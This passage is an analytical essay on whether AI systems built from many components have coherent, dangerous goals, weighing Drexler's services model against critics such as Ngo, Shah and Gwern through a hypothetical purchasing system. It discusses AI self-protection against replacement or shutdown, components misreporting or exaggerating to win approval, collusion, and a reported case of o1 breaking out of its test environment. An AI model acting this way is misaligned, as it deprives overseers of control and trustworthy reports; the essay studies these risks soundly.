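# Whether AI systems made of many parts have less coherent and less dangerous goals than unified agents

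## What it means for a system of many AI parts to have a goal

AI developers increasingly build systems from several models and software tools that divide up a task, carry it out and check one another's work. AI safety researchers disagree about whether such a system can have a goal of its own, and whether it is less dangerous than a single AI that plans and acts alone. Much of the classic argument that advanced AI is dangerous concerns a single machine with one lasting goal. If systems of many parts lack such goals, that argument does not apply to them without changes.

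The single-machine picture comes mostly from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* described AI far more capable than people as an agent with goals that its makers could easily get wrong. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Bostrom's Oxford colleague K. Eric Drexler instead described very capable AI as many services, each with a bounded task such as translation or design. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2019) connects this idea to Robin Hanson's earlier expectation of an ecosystem of many AIs, and to earlier talk of "tool AI", meaning software that does a job without pursuing goals. Several people to whom Alexander showed the review still thought superintelligent agents were more likely than superintelligent services.

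A unified agent is a single system that has one set of goals and makes and carries out its own plans to achieve them. Skeptics such as Drexler doubt that systems of many parts will behave like dangerous unified agents. Their critics expect integration, competition and optimization to give the whole system a coherent goal anyway. A third group thinks the argument over goals matters less than both sides suppose, because a system can do great harm without a coherent goal.

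### A purchasing system

Suppose a manufacturer hands its buying to a system of four AI components, each a model, agent or tool that does part of the system's work. The forecaster predicts how much steel and packaging the factory will use. The negotiator exchanges messages with suppliers and brings back offers. The checker rejects offers that break the company's rules. The planner splits the month's buying into tasks, assigns them to the other three components and combines the results into orders.

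A component in the planner's role is an orchestrator. The four together form a composite: a system of several components whose joint output is what affects the world. (Here the joint output is the orders. No supplier ever sees a forecast.)

Checking each of the four components separately would not show that the whole system works as intended. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) warns that a large system of agents can deadlock even when each agent is provably safe on its own. In the purchasing system, the negotiator might wait for the checker's approval before confirming a price, while the checker waits for a confirmed price before approving. No order would go out, even though every component was following its instructions. The paper also considers a single central agent impractical for large systems because of scale, delay and fault tolerance. The purchasing system can have a planner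 partly because it is small. A large composite may have no component with a view of the whole, and so lack the most obvious place to look for a goal.

### Two ways to ascribe a goal

A deadlock is a property of the whole system, but nobody would call it the system's goal. There are two main accounts of what else a property needs to count as a goal.

On one account, a system has a goal if the goal is represented somewhere inside it. Researchers can look for that representation with probes, small models that try to read a given piece of information from a neural network's internal activity. On the other account, a system has a goal if assuming it has that goal predicts what it will do when circumstances change. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* divides its question similarly, into internal representations and dispositions to act.

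Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, used both methods on one agent, the language model GPT-OSS-20B, as it moved through grid mazes toward a goal square. Rotating or mirroring a maze, or swapping its start and goal, did not significantly change performance, as one would expect if the goal square guided the agent's moves rather than some quirk of the layout. When they added a useless key to the maze, the agent picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went toward it. Assuming that the agent was trying to reach the goal square therefore predicted its behaviour well, but did not account for the moves toward the key. Probes also recovered a rough internal map, including the approximate positions of the agent and goal, and the agent's moves broadly fitted that map.

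Arghal and colleagues stress that behavior alone can be a misleading guide to an agent's goals. An agent that keeps failing may have the goal but lack the ability, and an agent may behave well in a test because doing so serves a different goal. Examining an agent's internals helps with both problems when the agent is a single network. A composite system has several networks, plus the messages that pass between them, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) cautions that methods for reading a single agent's goals may not apply easily to a group's.

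That report instead adopts the philosopher Daniel Dennett's standard of ascribing a goal to a system when doing so helps predict its behavior. It makes little sense to ascribe the goal of building a mound to a single termite, but ascribing it to the colony predicts the colony's behavior very well. The report's AI example is a set of moderation bots on a social network. Each bot only raises engagement or filters unwelcome posts, but together they push users' political views in one direction.

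The purchasing system could have a goal in this predictive sense and no other. Say the company scores the negotiator on the discount it wins from list price, and the largest supplier sets high list prices so that it can offer large discounts. The checker rejects incomplete paperwork, which newer suppliers often send. The forecaster has the longest delivery records for the largest supplier, so it predicts that supplier's deliveries most confidently, and the planner favors plans with little uncertainty. As a result, more and more orders go to the largest supplier. A probe of the four components would find representations of discounts, forms, delivery dates and uncertainty, but no goal of keeping the business with the largest supplier.

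Whether that outcome counts as a goal depends on whether the system still produces it when circumstances change. For example, a rival might cut its prices, but the checker rejects it over a missing form. If the company waives the form, the planner might avoid the rival because the forecaster has no records for it. If the company then replaces the negotiator with a different model scored in the same way, the orders might still return to the largest supplier. If this keeps happening, by a different route each time, we can predict more by saying "this system keeps its business with the largest supplier" than by describing any single component. The system then has a system-level goal, meaning an outcome that its components together reliably bring about across changed circumstances, whether or not any of them represents it. If the orders had moved to the rival as soon as its prices fell, the drift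 would have been only a side effect of prices.

Something like this already happens inside a common type of learning algorithm. An "actor" picks the actions that a "critic" scores highly, while the critic only learns to predict rewards accurately. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) argue that neither part maximizes reward, but the pair in effect does. Their paper, *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, turns the predictive standard into a formal test. In early 2025, there was much less evidence of collective agency in composites of advanced AI agents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* reported no known examples and called discussion of the subject "quite speculative".

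### Consistent choice and expected utility

Predicting a system from its goal works only if its choices hang together. The standard account of what that requires is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns choices among lotteries, a lottery being any option that leads to various outcomes with known probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives the theorem's four conditions, which in words are these:

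- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the chooser ranks one at least as high as the other.
- Transitivity: if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same chance of some third lottery leaves their order unchanged.

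If a chooser's ranking meets all four, there is a function u that assigns a number, a utility, to every outcome, such that the chooser always ranks lotteries by their expected utility:

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the possible outcomes of lottery L, and p₁ to pₙ are their probabilities. Suppose the purchasing system's choices fit a utility of 1 for a cheap delivery on time, 0.8 for an expensive one on time and 0 for a late one. A cheap supplier that is punctual 70% of the time then has an expected utility of 0.7. An expensive supplier that is punctual 95% of the time has an expected utility of 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, so the system chooses the expensive one. The utilities are unique except for the choice of zero and unit, which also differ between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

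The theorem guarantees that some utility function describes the choices, but not that anything inside the chooser corresponds to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, decision theorists disagree about what utility is. Some take it to be a real quantity, such as strength of desire, while others treat it as a convenient way to write down preferences. So even perfectly consistent choices would not settle whether a system represents a goal internally. The theorem's conditions can also be trivially easy to meet. Drexler points out that a system meets them if it never acts, acts only once, or values all outcomes equally. A utility function is informative about a system only if it rules out some behavior the system could otherwise have shown.

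The conditions can also be hard for a composite to meet, even when every component meets them. Suppose the forecaster, the negotiator and the checker vote on suppliers A, B and C. The forecaster ranks them A, B, C; the negotiator B, C, A; the checker C, A, B. By two votes to one, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Each voter is consistent, but the composite's choices form a cycle, so no utility function fits them. The same components would make a consistent composite under a different voting rule, or with a planner that overrides the vote.

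### Why long-range goals favor survival and resources

The theorem doesn't restrict what the utilities are about, so a system with perfectly consistent preferences might care only about the wording of its next sentence. Showing that consistent choice leads to danger requires a separate argument, which Bostrom named the instrumental convergence thesis.

The argument starts with an agent that has a final goal about the future and chooses actions by working out their consequences. For a wide range of such goals, the agent is more likely to succeed if it continues to exist, its goal stays unchanged, and it gains more intelligence, better technology and more resources. These are the five subgoals that Drexler lists from Bostrom's book. A capable planner would find them without a designer putting them there. Giving the agent a narrow final goal offers little protection. Drexler recalls Marvin Minsky,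 a founder of AI research, remarking around 1990 that even the aim of playing the best possible chess could be served by converting all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery.

The argument depends heavily on the condition that the goal concerns the future. Drexler's counterexample is a translation system, whose task ends once it has translated the current sentence, however much intelligence that takes. If the task of the planner in the purchasing system is to place today's steel order, it gains nothing by resisting replacement tomorrow. But if its task is to minimize the cost of steel over ten years, and it is good enough at predicting consequences, it has a reason to prevent the company from replacing it with a worse planner. Self-protection is behavior that keeps a system or its goal from being changed, replaced or shut down, and this argument is the main reason to expect it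 from machines that nobody designed to protect themselves.

It is less clear how far the argument applies to composites, because it assumes that something does the planning. In the purchasing system that drifts toward its largest supplier, no component works out that a shutdown would end the drift, so the system-level goal gives none of them a reason to resist one. Self-protection would have to arise in some other way. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* suggests that agents might come to rely on each other so heavily that keeping the group going serves a purpose for the collective, though not for any member alone.

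### Three things called coherence

Writers on all sides call systems "coherent" or "incoherent", and they do not always mean the same property.

Choice coherence is the property from the theorem: choices that fit one consistent ranking of outcomes. The circular vote on suppliers lacks it.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, instead focus on whether a system's errors are consistent. They run a model many times on the same task and split its error into two parts, error = bias² + variance. Bias is how far the average result is from the right one, and variance is how widely the results scatter around their average. Error incoherence is variance divided by total error, so it runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the factory needs 100 tons of steel, and one purchasing system always orders 120 tons while another orders 80 tons half the time and 120 the other half. The average squared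 error is 400 for both, but error incoherence is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. Hägele and colleagues associate consistent errors with consistent pursuit of a wrong goal, and inconsistent errors with industrial accidents.

Finally, "coherent" can mean that the parts work toward the same outcome. The purchasing system is deliberately not fully coherent in this sense, because the company wants a checker that rejects some of what the negotiator proposes.

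A system can easily have one of these properties without the other. If the negotiator always recommends the cheapest offer and the checker always rejects it, the company buys from the second-cheapest supplier every time, so the mistakes are regular even though the parts are opposed. A skeptic who cites the internal conflict and a critic who cites the regular behavior can both be right about this system. Four copies of one model with the same instructions work toward the same goal, but may order a different tonnage on each run because the model's output is partly random.

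### Three parts of danger

"Dangerous" also covers three questions: how likely a system is to cause harm, how large the harm would be, and how easily people could notice and correct it.

A purchasing system that occasionally orders the wrong bolts scores badly only on likelihood, because the harm is small and the bolts can be returned. The drift toward one supplier is harder to judge. No single order does damage, so nobody is alerted, and if the rival suppliers close for lack of business, the company cannot undo that by switching the system off. The "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, to which trading algorithms contributed, was the opposite case. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* reports that the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, but that trading could be halted temporarily.

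A change in a system's design can improve one of these and worsen another. Adding a second checker to the purchasing system should make a bad order less likely, but it also gives engineers another component to examine when a bad order gets through. Self-protection mostly affects correction. A system that people can stop at any time can still do harm before they notice, but if a system works to prevent people from stopping it, even a small fault can persist.

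## The case that a system of AI services is not an agent

Drexler bases the skeptics' case on how companies develop AI. Engineers build a system for a job, test it, release it and later replace it. The jobs they automate increasingly include steps in AI development itself, such as designing a network or checking a trained model. If that continues, Drexler expects a pool of AI services that can collectively do any task, because one of the services will be developing new ones. He calls this comprehensive AI services, where "comprehensive" is meant to be as broad as "general" in "artificial general intelligence". These services could then improve AI very quickly without any single system rewriting itself.

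In this picture, any of the services might be superintelligent, and some might be agents. Drexler claims that the pool as a whole can deliver what people want from a superintelligent agent without being one. He restated the case in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (January 2026), which describes intelligence as a resource, not an entity. He notes that by then systems of many components had become dominant and orchestration had become central to them. Across the two works, his argument rests on six premises, some much stronger than others.

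### Consistent choice is a weak requirement

Drexler says that people discussing AI safety informally have often assumed that a group of rational AI agents must itself be a rational agent. This assumption can seem alarming because, by the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, any group that chooses consistently would look like the utility maximizer Bostrom warned about.

Drexler replies that a highly intelligent service can meet the theorem's conditions as trivially as a system that never acts. A translation service, for example, is a fixed function from one string of text to another. Better knowledge and reasoning improve its translations, but it cannot show inconsistent preferences about the world, because translating is all it does. The same is true of a service that predicts the outcome of an action or whether people would approve of that outcome. Engineers could build a car that drives wherever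 its passenger chooses and uses a superintelligent service's predictions of human disapproval to decide how to steer.

This is a good reply to anyone who argues that a system is dangerous because it is consistent, but it applies much less to composites. Suppose the forecaster in the purchasing system is a fixed function of this kind. The planner calls it, places an order, records what arrives and calls it again with the new data. The forecaster still has no preferences, but the loop around it produces a long series of choices, which may follow a pattern. A contributor to the online discussion of *ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* grants that language models don't seem to have preferences that are coherent over time unless a prompt or scaffold (the ordinary software that feeds a model its instructions and acts on its outputs) is meant to give them some. Composites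 usually have a scaffold, so this concession may not cover them.

### Rational parts need not add up to a maximizer

Suppose instead that every component has a utility function. Drexler points out that there is no canonical way to combine these functions, partly because the zero and unit of each are arbitrary. Say the negotiator assigns supplier A a utility of 1 and supplier B a utility of 0, while the checker gives A 0 and B 0.6. Adding the numbers gives A 1 and B 0.6, so the pair should pick A. But doubling the checker's utilities to 0 and 1.2 describes the same preferences, and now the pair should pick B, so the components' preferences alone don't determine which sum is right.

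Rational agents can also reach an outcome that they all like less than an available alternative. The deadlocked negotiator and checker are in that position if both would rather see an order go out. And clients often want the parts to conflict, because a service that proposes plans is more useful alongside a rival that criticizes them.

Drexler correctly concludes that a system of rational agents need not maximize any utility function. But his claim that systems of competing services "cannot usefully be regarded as unitary agents" doesn't follow from the difficulty of combining utilities, because an engineer can choose a weighting even if none is canonical. If the company has the planner maximize a total in which one point of the checker's score is worth two of the negotiator's, the composite has a utility function. (The economist John Harsanyi proved that, on certain assumptions, a consistent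 group has to use a weighted sum.) A composite can also pursue something that isn't a combination of its parts' goals, as the actor-critic pair does with reward.

### A client can question one part about another

Drexler's further objection, which he considers more fundamental, is that someone who deals with a group of agents can choose which member to talk to. The manufacturer can show the negotiator's offer to the checker, or to a rival negotiator, and compare the answers. Anyone who models the group as a single agent wrongly assumes that the manufacturer has only one party to talk to.

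The difference is useful to whoever oversees the system, but the single-agent model might still predict its behavior well. A journalist can interview two executives of a company separately and still be right to expect the company to pursue profit. Likewise, whether the purchasing system reliably keeps buying from the largest supplier depends on the orders it places, not on how many of its components answer questions.

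Talking to one part is also possible only for people with access to the parts. Suppliers see only orders and the negotiator's messages. Drexler himself expects one service to be a seamless interface to all the others, and a customer who knows only that interface is in much the same position as the suppliers.

A second opinion helps most when it comes from a component with different faults. Drexler stresses diversity among components for this reason, and because it would make collusion harder. Composites built on one language model may have little diversity. A forum comment, *ChatGPT-4 is more unified than one would have expected*, objects to Drexler's modular picture because the copies of a model have the same memories and all change when the developer upgrades the model. The commenter adds that a human being, the classic example of a single agent, arguably has more internal conflict than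 ChatGPT. If all four components of the purchasing system are one model with four prompts, the manufacturer can question each component but may get the same opinion from all of them.

### Bounded tasks give no reason to seek power

Drexler's most important premise for safety is that useful work comes in tasks that end. The argument that AI will seek survival and resources applies to goals about the future, and he thinks practically none of the work people want from AI requires such goals. His hardest case is curing cancer, which the AI safety researcher Nate Soares had used to show how a reasonable-sounding assignment might lead a superintelligent agent to steal resources and kidnap people as test subjects. Drexler replies that nobody would organize biomedical research as one task. It consists of modeling biological systems, running experiments, reviewing proposals, allocating money and much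 else. Different services would do these jobs, under the oversight of regulators, doctors and patients, and none would need the goal of ending cancer.

He adds that stronger optimization should make a bounded service safer. Abilities that don't help with the task use computing power, so a developer who penalizes that use will remove them. He writes that optimized components will therefore have no spare capacity to think about world domination.

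That part of the argument no longer holds up well. Drexler's example in 2019 was that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path, but general language models now translate, plan routes and write code. His recent essay *The Resource Frame* (revised January 2026) instead places the limits on a component's authority and resources, and explicitly not on its capability. The people running a system have to set and enforce these limits, because efficient engineering doesn't produce them automatically.

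A harder test is a series of bounded tasks that continues indefinitely. Suppose the purchasing system can pay $1 million for exclusive rights to a steel mill's spare capacity, which would save $50,000 every month. If the planner's task is only this month's buying, it rejects the deal, which loses $950,000 in that month. Over ten years, the deal would save 120 × $50,000 = $6 million, for a net gain of $5 million. If the company runs 120 monthly tasks in a row and scores the planner on each month separately, the planner still rejects the deal every time. The series runs for ten years, but no part of it has a ten-year goal, so the premise holds.

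The argument fails once something chooses the monthly tasks for their long-run effect. Suppose the planner, as orchestrator, writes each assignment to minimize costs over ten years. It would tell the negotiator to buy the rights, and the negotiator's task, closing the deal by Friday, would still be bounded. The orchestrator would also have the usual reason to keep the company from replacing it with a worse one. The company might even get long-range behavior without a long-range planner, by running several versions of the system side by side for years and copying whichever had the lowest total costs. The company would therefore need to limit the process that picks the tasks as well as each task, and it has a $5 million incentive not to limit that process.

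### People can keep the long-range choices

Drexler proposes to avoid this problem by separating the people or systems that plan from those that decide. He takes the idea from institutions, where planning staff draw up alternatives, decision-makers pick one, operating units carry out tasks with fixed scopes and budgets, and reviewers report what went wrong so that everyone can revise. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* notes that people send spacecraft to the Moon this way, although no single person understands everything involved. In the AI version, competing models write plans and criticize each other's, people choose among the plans with AI advice, specialized systems do the work, and other systems assess the results.

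Drexler had earlier called such arrangements "open agencies". An agent may resist changes to its goal, whereas a planning model takes its goal from the prompt. Changing the prompt produces a different plan, and people can discard a plan without resistance.

Competition might still push people to hand over their decisions to AI. Drexler expects this for tactical decisions that depend on speed, as in missile defense and high-frequency trading. Strategic decisions usually allow more time, and he argues that a system able to make excellent decisions could instead suggest excellent options. Even someone in a hurry can choose from a short list. In the steel-mill example, the planner would propose the deal and the head of purchasing would approve it. The company would still get its $5 million, and the planner's task would end when it delivered the proposal.

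Whether an adviser gains by exaggerating then depends on how the company scores proposals. Suppose a deal is worth 10 to the company, and an honest description gives it an even chance of approval. An adviser scored on results has an expected score of 0.5 × 10 = 5. If exaggeration raises the chance of approval to 90%, the expected score rises to 9. Drexler suggests scoring advice on the value it would have if the client accepted it. That is 10 in both cases, so exaggeration gains nothing, but someone has to estimate the value of advice that clients reject. Drexler admits that competition may favor the systems with the most appealing advice over those with the best.

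The comparison with institutions also raises a problem, because corporations separate planning, execution and review, yet many still act as if they had goals of their own, including staying in business. A commenter on *the open agency model* points out that a system can drift in directions nobody would like even if all its components are ethical, and cites misaligned corporations made up of good people.

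The purchasing system's drift toward its largest supplier would be hard for a human decision-maker to catch, because it consists entirely of small tactical choices and nobody lists depending on one supplier as an option to decide on. A reviewer who looked at a year of orders might notice the drift, but someone would first have to think of assigning that review.

### Developers select for performance, not survival

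According to Drexler, many people expect AI to protect itself because every intelligence they have met came from evolution. Organisms that failed to preserve themselves left no descendants, so survival shaped all their abilities. AI developers instead keep the parameters that reduce errors on training tasks, and the designs and training methods that produce useful systems. They do not optimize for a system's own persistence.

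The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, draws a similar contrast between the drives of evolved creatures, which hold in every context, and the narrow targets of programmed systems. Drexler's *Why intelligence isn’t a thing* adds that AI development typically separates learning from doing. Developers can train a model, test it and then deploy a copy that no longer changes. (A composite that keeps records from one task to the next can change its behavior anyway, even if every model in it stays fixed.)

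Drexler compares AI systems to domestic animals, which people bred to be useful and pleasing at some cost to their fitness in the wild. The comparison partly undermines his premise, because a dog still runs from danger. Breeders started with an animal that had survival drives and had little reason to remove them. Similarly, developers of language models start with text by people who value their lives and often seek power. In *The Resource Frame*, Drexler accepts that models learn these patterns and can act on them when the context activates them. He calls such agency "contingent" and also traces it to reinforcement learning, design choices and profit maximization. He argues that developers can address it through training, design and governance, whereas a foundational drive would be much harder to counter.

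So the premise is about where self-protection would come from and doesn't settle how often it will appear. Self-protection may be harder to predict in composite systems, because one component's output is often another's context. If the planner forwards a message that the company is considering a new system, that message could activate a learned pattern of self-protection in the negotiator, even though nobody wrote a prompt about survival.

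Selection also acts on whole products, since companies keep the ones that customers like. Drexler agrees, and he thinks the resulting pressure to please people could be catastrophic in its own way. He gives the example of social media algorithms, which he thinks have caused addiction and polarization by doing well on the measures companies chose for them.

### What Drexler concedes

In the same chapter as his argument about utilities, Drexler accepts that people could combine services to produce any agent behavior, up to that of a unified superintelligent agent. He also calls the unintended emergence of problematic agent behavior "a real concern", because evolution produced powerful agents from simpler cognitive systems. He expects harmful interactions among services to be routine, and finds some reassurance in that, because researchers would know such failures from experience. In the classic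 story, by contrast, an unprepared humanity suddenly confronts a world-transforming agent. But routine failures are reassuring only to the extent that they resemble the dangerous ones.

In a later chapter, Drexler adds that services that interact closely might develop risky agent-like behavior that nobody intended, and he sees "no bright line between agents and non-agents". He therefore wants research on agents to continue alongside research on well-structured systems, so that designers can recognize agent-like behavior. He considers people who build open-ended agents on purpose particularly difficult to deal with. One of his examples is a system with full internet access that learns by reinforcement to increase the flow of money into certain accounts. It might bet that an asset will lose value, then manipulate the news or crash a power grid to make that happen. Advanced AI services would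 make such agents easier to build, and Drexler thinks people will probably build general-purpose agents unless someone actively prevents it.

With these concessions, Drexler's case depends on what people can build. In *The Resource Frame*, he says his opponents need to show that dangerous autonomous agency emerges in all sufficiently capable AI, while he needs only to show that some designs avoid it. That is fair to an opponent who thinks agency is inevitable. But a critic could instead claim that most of the composite systems companies have reason to build will act like agents, and one safe design wouldn't refute that.

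*How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* (2026), a sympathetic guide, describes his work as an account of what people could build, not quite a prediction or a prescription. It finds that he says little about several questions, including when people would want agents anyway. The steel-mill deal suggests one answer. A head of purchasing who has approved fifty such proposals in a row, all of them good, may decide to stop reading them and give the orchestrator the ten-year goal.

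## The case that integration will give the whole a goal

Drexler's critics expect the head of purchasing who stops reading proposals to be the normal case. Richard Ngo's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) describes a chief executive who gets strategic advice from one AI and has another carry it out. Ngo argues that once the executive can no longer improve on the advice or the execution, the company has no reason to keep an executive. Its AIs then consolidate into one system that both decides and acts, and that may well have an unbounded goal like "maximise shareholder value". Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had discussed the services model with Drexler several times, reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

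So the two sides disagree less about what a merged system would be like than about whether competition will produce one.

### Strong parts and weak parts

Ngo sums up his objections as a dilemma. More powerful services are harder to make safe, but less powerful ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. He accepts that services will probably replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman system, but he doubts that services will stay competitive after that.

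One reason is that many tasks don't split cleanly. While writing his comments on Drexler's ideas, Ngo had to keep in mind an overall impression of them, which came from conversations and essays and kept changing as he wrote. He doesn't see how a service for understanding ideas could hand that impression to a service for writing essays. Ngo claims that modules with roles people can specify, or even understand, will lose to modules that training shapes freely. He points out that if any useful piece of computation counted as a service, so would each lobe of the human brain, and their combination would be unsafe in all the usual ways.

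People use mostly the same mental faculties for all their tasks. If different AI services also turn out to need similar faculties, it will be cheaper to build one system that has them. Finally, an overseer has to combine the services when a new task arises. Ngo thinks this overseer would need a broad understanding of the world and long training episodes, and that if it ended up with goals of its own, it could use the other services to pursue them.

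Nate Soares puts the dilemma more starkly in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), where he answers an "Imaginary Eric" and warns that he may be misrepresenting the real one. If engineers split AI into services, he expects that either the services will miss "the heart of intelligence" and not matter, or one of them will contain enough general intelligence to bring the whole alignment problem with it. Unlike Ngo's version, his leaves no room for services that are strong enough to be useful and still weak enough to check.

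An online reply to Soares objected that the services model never assumed limited intelligence. Drexler argues that even superintelligent systems would find it hard to collude under conditions that engineers can easily arrange. The correction is fair, but it means that if a component is intelligent enough to have its own goals, the safety of the composite depends on those conditions, including what the component can see, whom it can talk to and what it is allowed to do.

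### Shah and Drexler on integration

The most detailed argument about competition took place in emails between Drexler and Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher. Shah summarized Drexler's report in 2019 and then published parts of the correspondence.

Shah expected services to come first and integrated systems to gradually replace them. He claimed that for any particular task, an opaque and unstructured system will outperform a transparent collection of services once it has enough computing power, data and model size. His main evidence was the record of end-to-end training, in which developers adjust all of a system's parts together to improve the final result. It had brought large gains in computer vision and language processing, where engineers used to build separate stages by hand. He also pointed to psychology, where decades of explicit theory about people still do much worse than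 everyone's intuitive sense of other people. Humans do break up large tasks, but Shah suspected they do so because their brains are small.

Drexler thought this appearance of simplicity was an illusion. Some mechanism must integrate the abilities inside an opaque agent, and engineers could use the same mechanism to connect services. He also thought Shah was generalizing from narrow systems. A speech recognizer has one input and one output, so developers can train it end to end. A broad set of abilities has many inputs and outputs, and looks more like a wide network than a chain. Drexler expected direct links between most abilities to be sparse, because subjects like organic synthesis, celestial mechanics and ancient Greek have little to do with each other. He thought this was true of the tasks themselves, regardless of the size of the brain doing them. If he is right, modularity makes a system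 more general, because a component that does one thing well can serve many others.

Shah conceded that structured systems would cope better with situations unlike their training, and limited his claim to performance on a given task. But he thought that closer connections between services would also make them more opaque, so the safety advantages would shrink as performance improved.

A reader of the exchange proposed training two networks on unrelated tasks, connecting their internal layers, and seeing how strong the connections become. Drexler's view would be supported if training a game-playing network and a translator together left the connections near zero. Strong connections would support Shah, although they wouldn't show that the combined network had a goal.

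Shah separated the question of whether AI systems will be opaque and well integrated from whether they will pursue long-term goals. He disagreed with Drexler on the first question but was not sure how much they disagreed on the second. He thought it reasonable to predict that even integrated systems would be specialized for bounded tasks and would not search broadly for long-term plans. His remaining worry was "inner optimizers", trained networks that themselves search for ways to achieve some goal, possibly not the one their developers intended.

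### Training every service on one objective

Another commenter on the exchange asked why services couldn't be both modular and trained end to end. Suppose a language service supplies a text classifier, a keyboard's autocorrect and a translator. Each could send its errors back to the language service, which would adjust itself to reduce them. The services would then form a single computation graph, a network of calculations in which a training algorithm can trace how each part affected the final result. The commenter conjectured that a set of services trained this way is equivalent to some agent that maximizes utility. The developer chooses a weight for each service's errors and trains every part to reduce the same weighted total, so the system doesn't need a canonical way to combine the components' utilities.

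Joint training can also change what a component does without changing its name. Suppose the factory needs 100 tons of steel this month. The price is $1,000 a ton, or $800 a ton on orders of at least 120 tons. If the company trains the forecaster for accuracy, it will predict 100 tons, and the bill will be $100,000. If the company instead trains all four components together to reduce the bill, the forecaster will learn to predict 120 tons, because that makes the planner order enough to get the discount, which lowers the bill to $96,000. An engineer who examined the forecaster alone would find a 20% error and no reason for it. Critics use "integration" to mean training or connecting components so closely that they can no longer be understood separately.

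The purchasing system now has something closer to a goal than when each component had its own score. But the conjecture goes too far when it assumes that a system trained on an objective also pursues it. The system has a system-level goal if it finds the cheapest order wherever the supplier sets the discount threshold. If the supplier raises the threshold to 150 tons and the forecaster keeps predicting 120, the system is only repeating a behavior that used to save money.

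Even then, if the company trains the system on each month's bill separately, the system's goal extends only to the end of the month. Integration can make the parts work toward the same outcome, but how far ahead the goal extends depends on what the developer measures and over what period. The critics therefore also need a reason to expect long-range goals.

### Why tools might become agents

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern offers such a reason in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Gwern thinks people will prefer agents to tool AIs, which only give information and leave the decisions to people. The first advantage of agents is that they don't have to wait for a human. Suppose the purchasing system needs half an hour to prepare an order and the head of purchasing needs half an hour to approve it. Even an infinitely fast AI would only halve the total time. Any further time savings would have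 to come from the approval, so the better the AI gets, the more the company gains by removing that step.

The human may also start to make the results worse. Gwern gives the history of "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. From around 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

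Gwern's other argument is that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose which data to study, how long to compute and what to look up will learn more from the same resources. An agent can also match any tool by only answering questions, provided it has learned when acting doesn't help. This argument is less of a problem for Drexler, because most of these choices serve a task that ends.

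The economic argument applies more directly, because it gives companies a reason to hand over decisions as well as tasks. A commenter on Ngo's post replied that people could stay in charge the way drivers do with Google Maps, following nearly every instruction but checking that the road isn't closed. Since AI would do most of the thinking, a human check need not slow a company much. Ngo answered that this makes the AI the chief executive and the human the board of directors. The commenter thought people still have considerable control over chief executives, at least compared with the control they would have over a superintelligence with a long-term goal.

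*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes further than Gwern. It argues that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more driven, whether or not their makers want agents, and that the leading developers do want them. Its examples include OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. This shows initiative in pursuit of an assigned task, but it doesn't explain why that initiative would continue after the task ends.

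### One general model, many tasks

Since 2019, developers have built foundation models, which neither side quite described. They train such a model once on broad data and then adapt it to many tasks with little extra training. Drexler's report appeared a month before OpenAI's GPT-2 and didn't discuss these models. In a 2023 retrospective, Matthew Barnett argued that this omission was the main flaw in the report's picture, which he otherwise still largely accepted. Readers of the report had imagined developers training a new model from scratch for each task, which would be extremely wasteful.

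In Barnett's hypothetical example, automating each task separately costs $1 trillion, so automating ten tasks costs $10 trillion. If a general model instead costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs $1 billion, ten tasks cost $1.009 trillion. The second arrangement favors the few companies that can afford the general model. It also means that most important AIs will be built on a handful of base models, so a flaw in one base model can affect many components.

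Ngo's argument about shared faculties therefore held up well, and so did Shah's expectation that large, opaque models would beat structured ones at language. Drexler acknowledged in 2023 that he had expected specialized systems to provide specialized services. He also granted that language models weakened, though not decisively, his argument that putting broad abilities into one agent adds needless complexity. But he pointed out that people adapt and prompt general models for particular jobs, so a general model can still fill a narrow role. Barnett also expected some specialization to survive, because smaller models cost less to run.

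Drexler's forecast was more accurate about how companies use the models. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 deployed or pilot systems between April and November 2025. In 16 of the 20 cases from the interviews, people had laid out the sequence of tasks in advance. One system that helps clinicians get insurance approvals always looks up the coverage, reviews the medical necessity and then identifies risks. The AI works on its own within each step but can't change the steps. In the survey, 59% of systems combined several models, although only 22 builders answered that question.

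Drexler expected modular systems because abilities have few links between them, but the teams had other reasons. Pan and colleagues found that teams deliberately gave up some capability to keep control, and that some ran several models only because switching to a newer one would break a workflow built around an older one. Shah could accept all of this, since he never denied that modular systems are easier to control.

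End-to-end training mostly did not extend beyond the model. Seventeen of the 20 cases used closed models, and 14 used the developer's models without modification, so those teams could not have trained their composites as one computation graph. In the forecaster example, the company could change the prompts but not the forecaster.

### What happens when developers train the parts together

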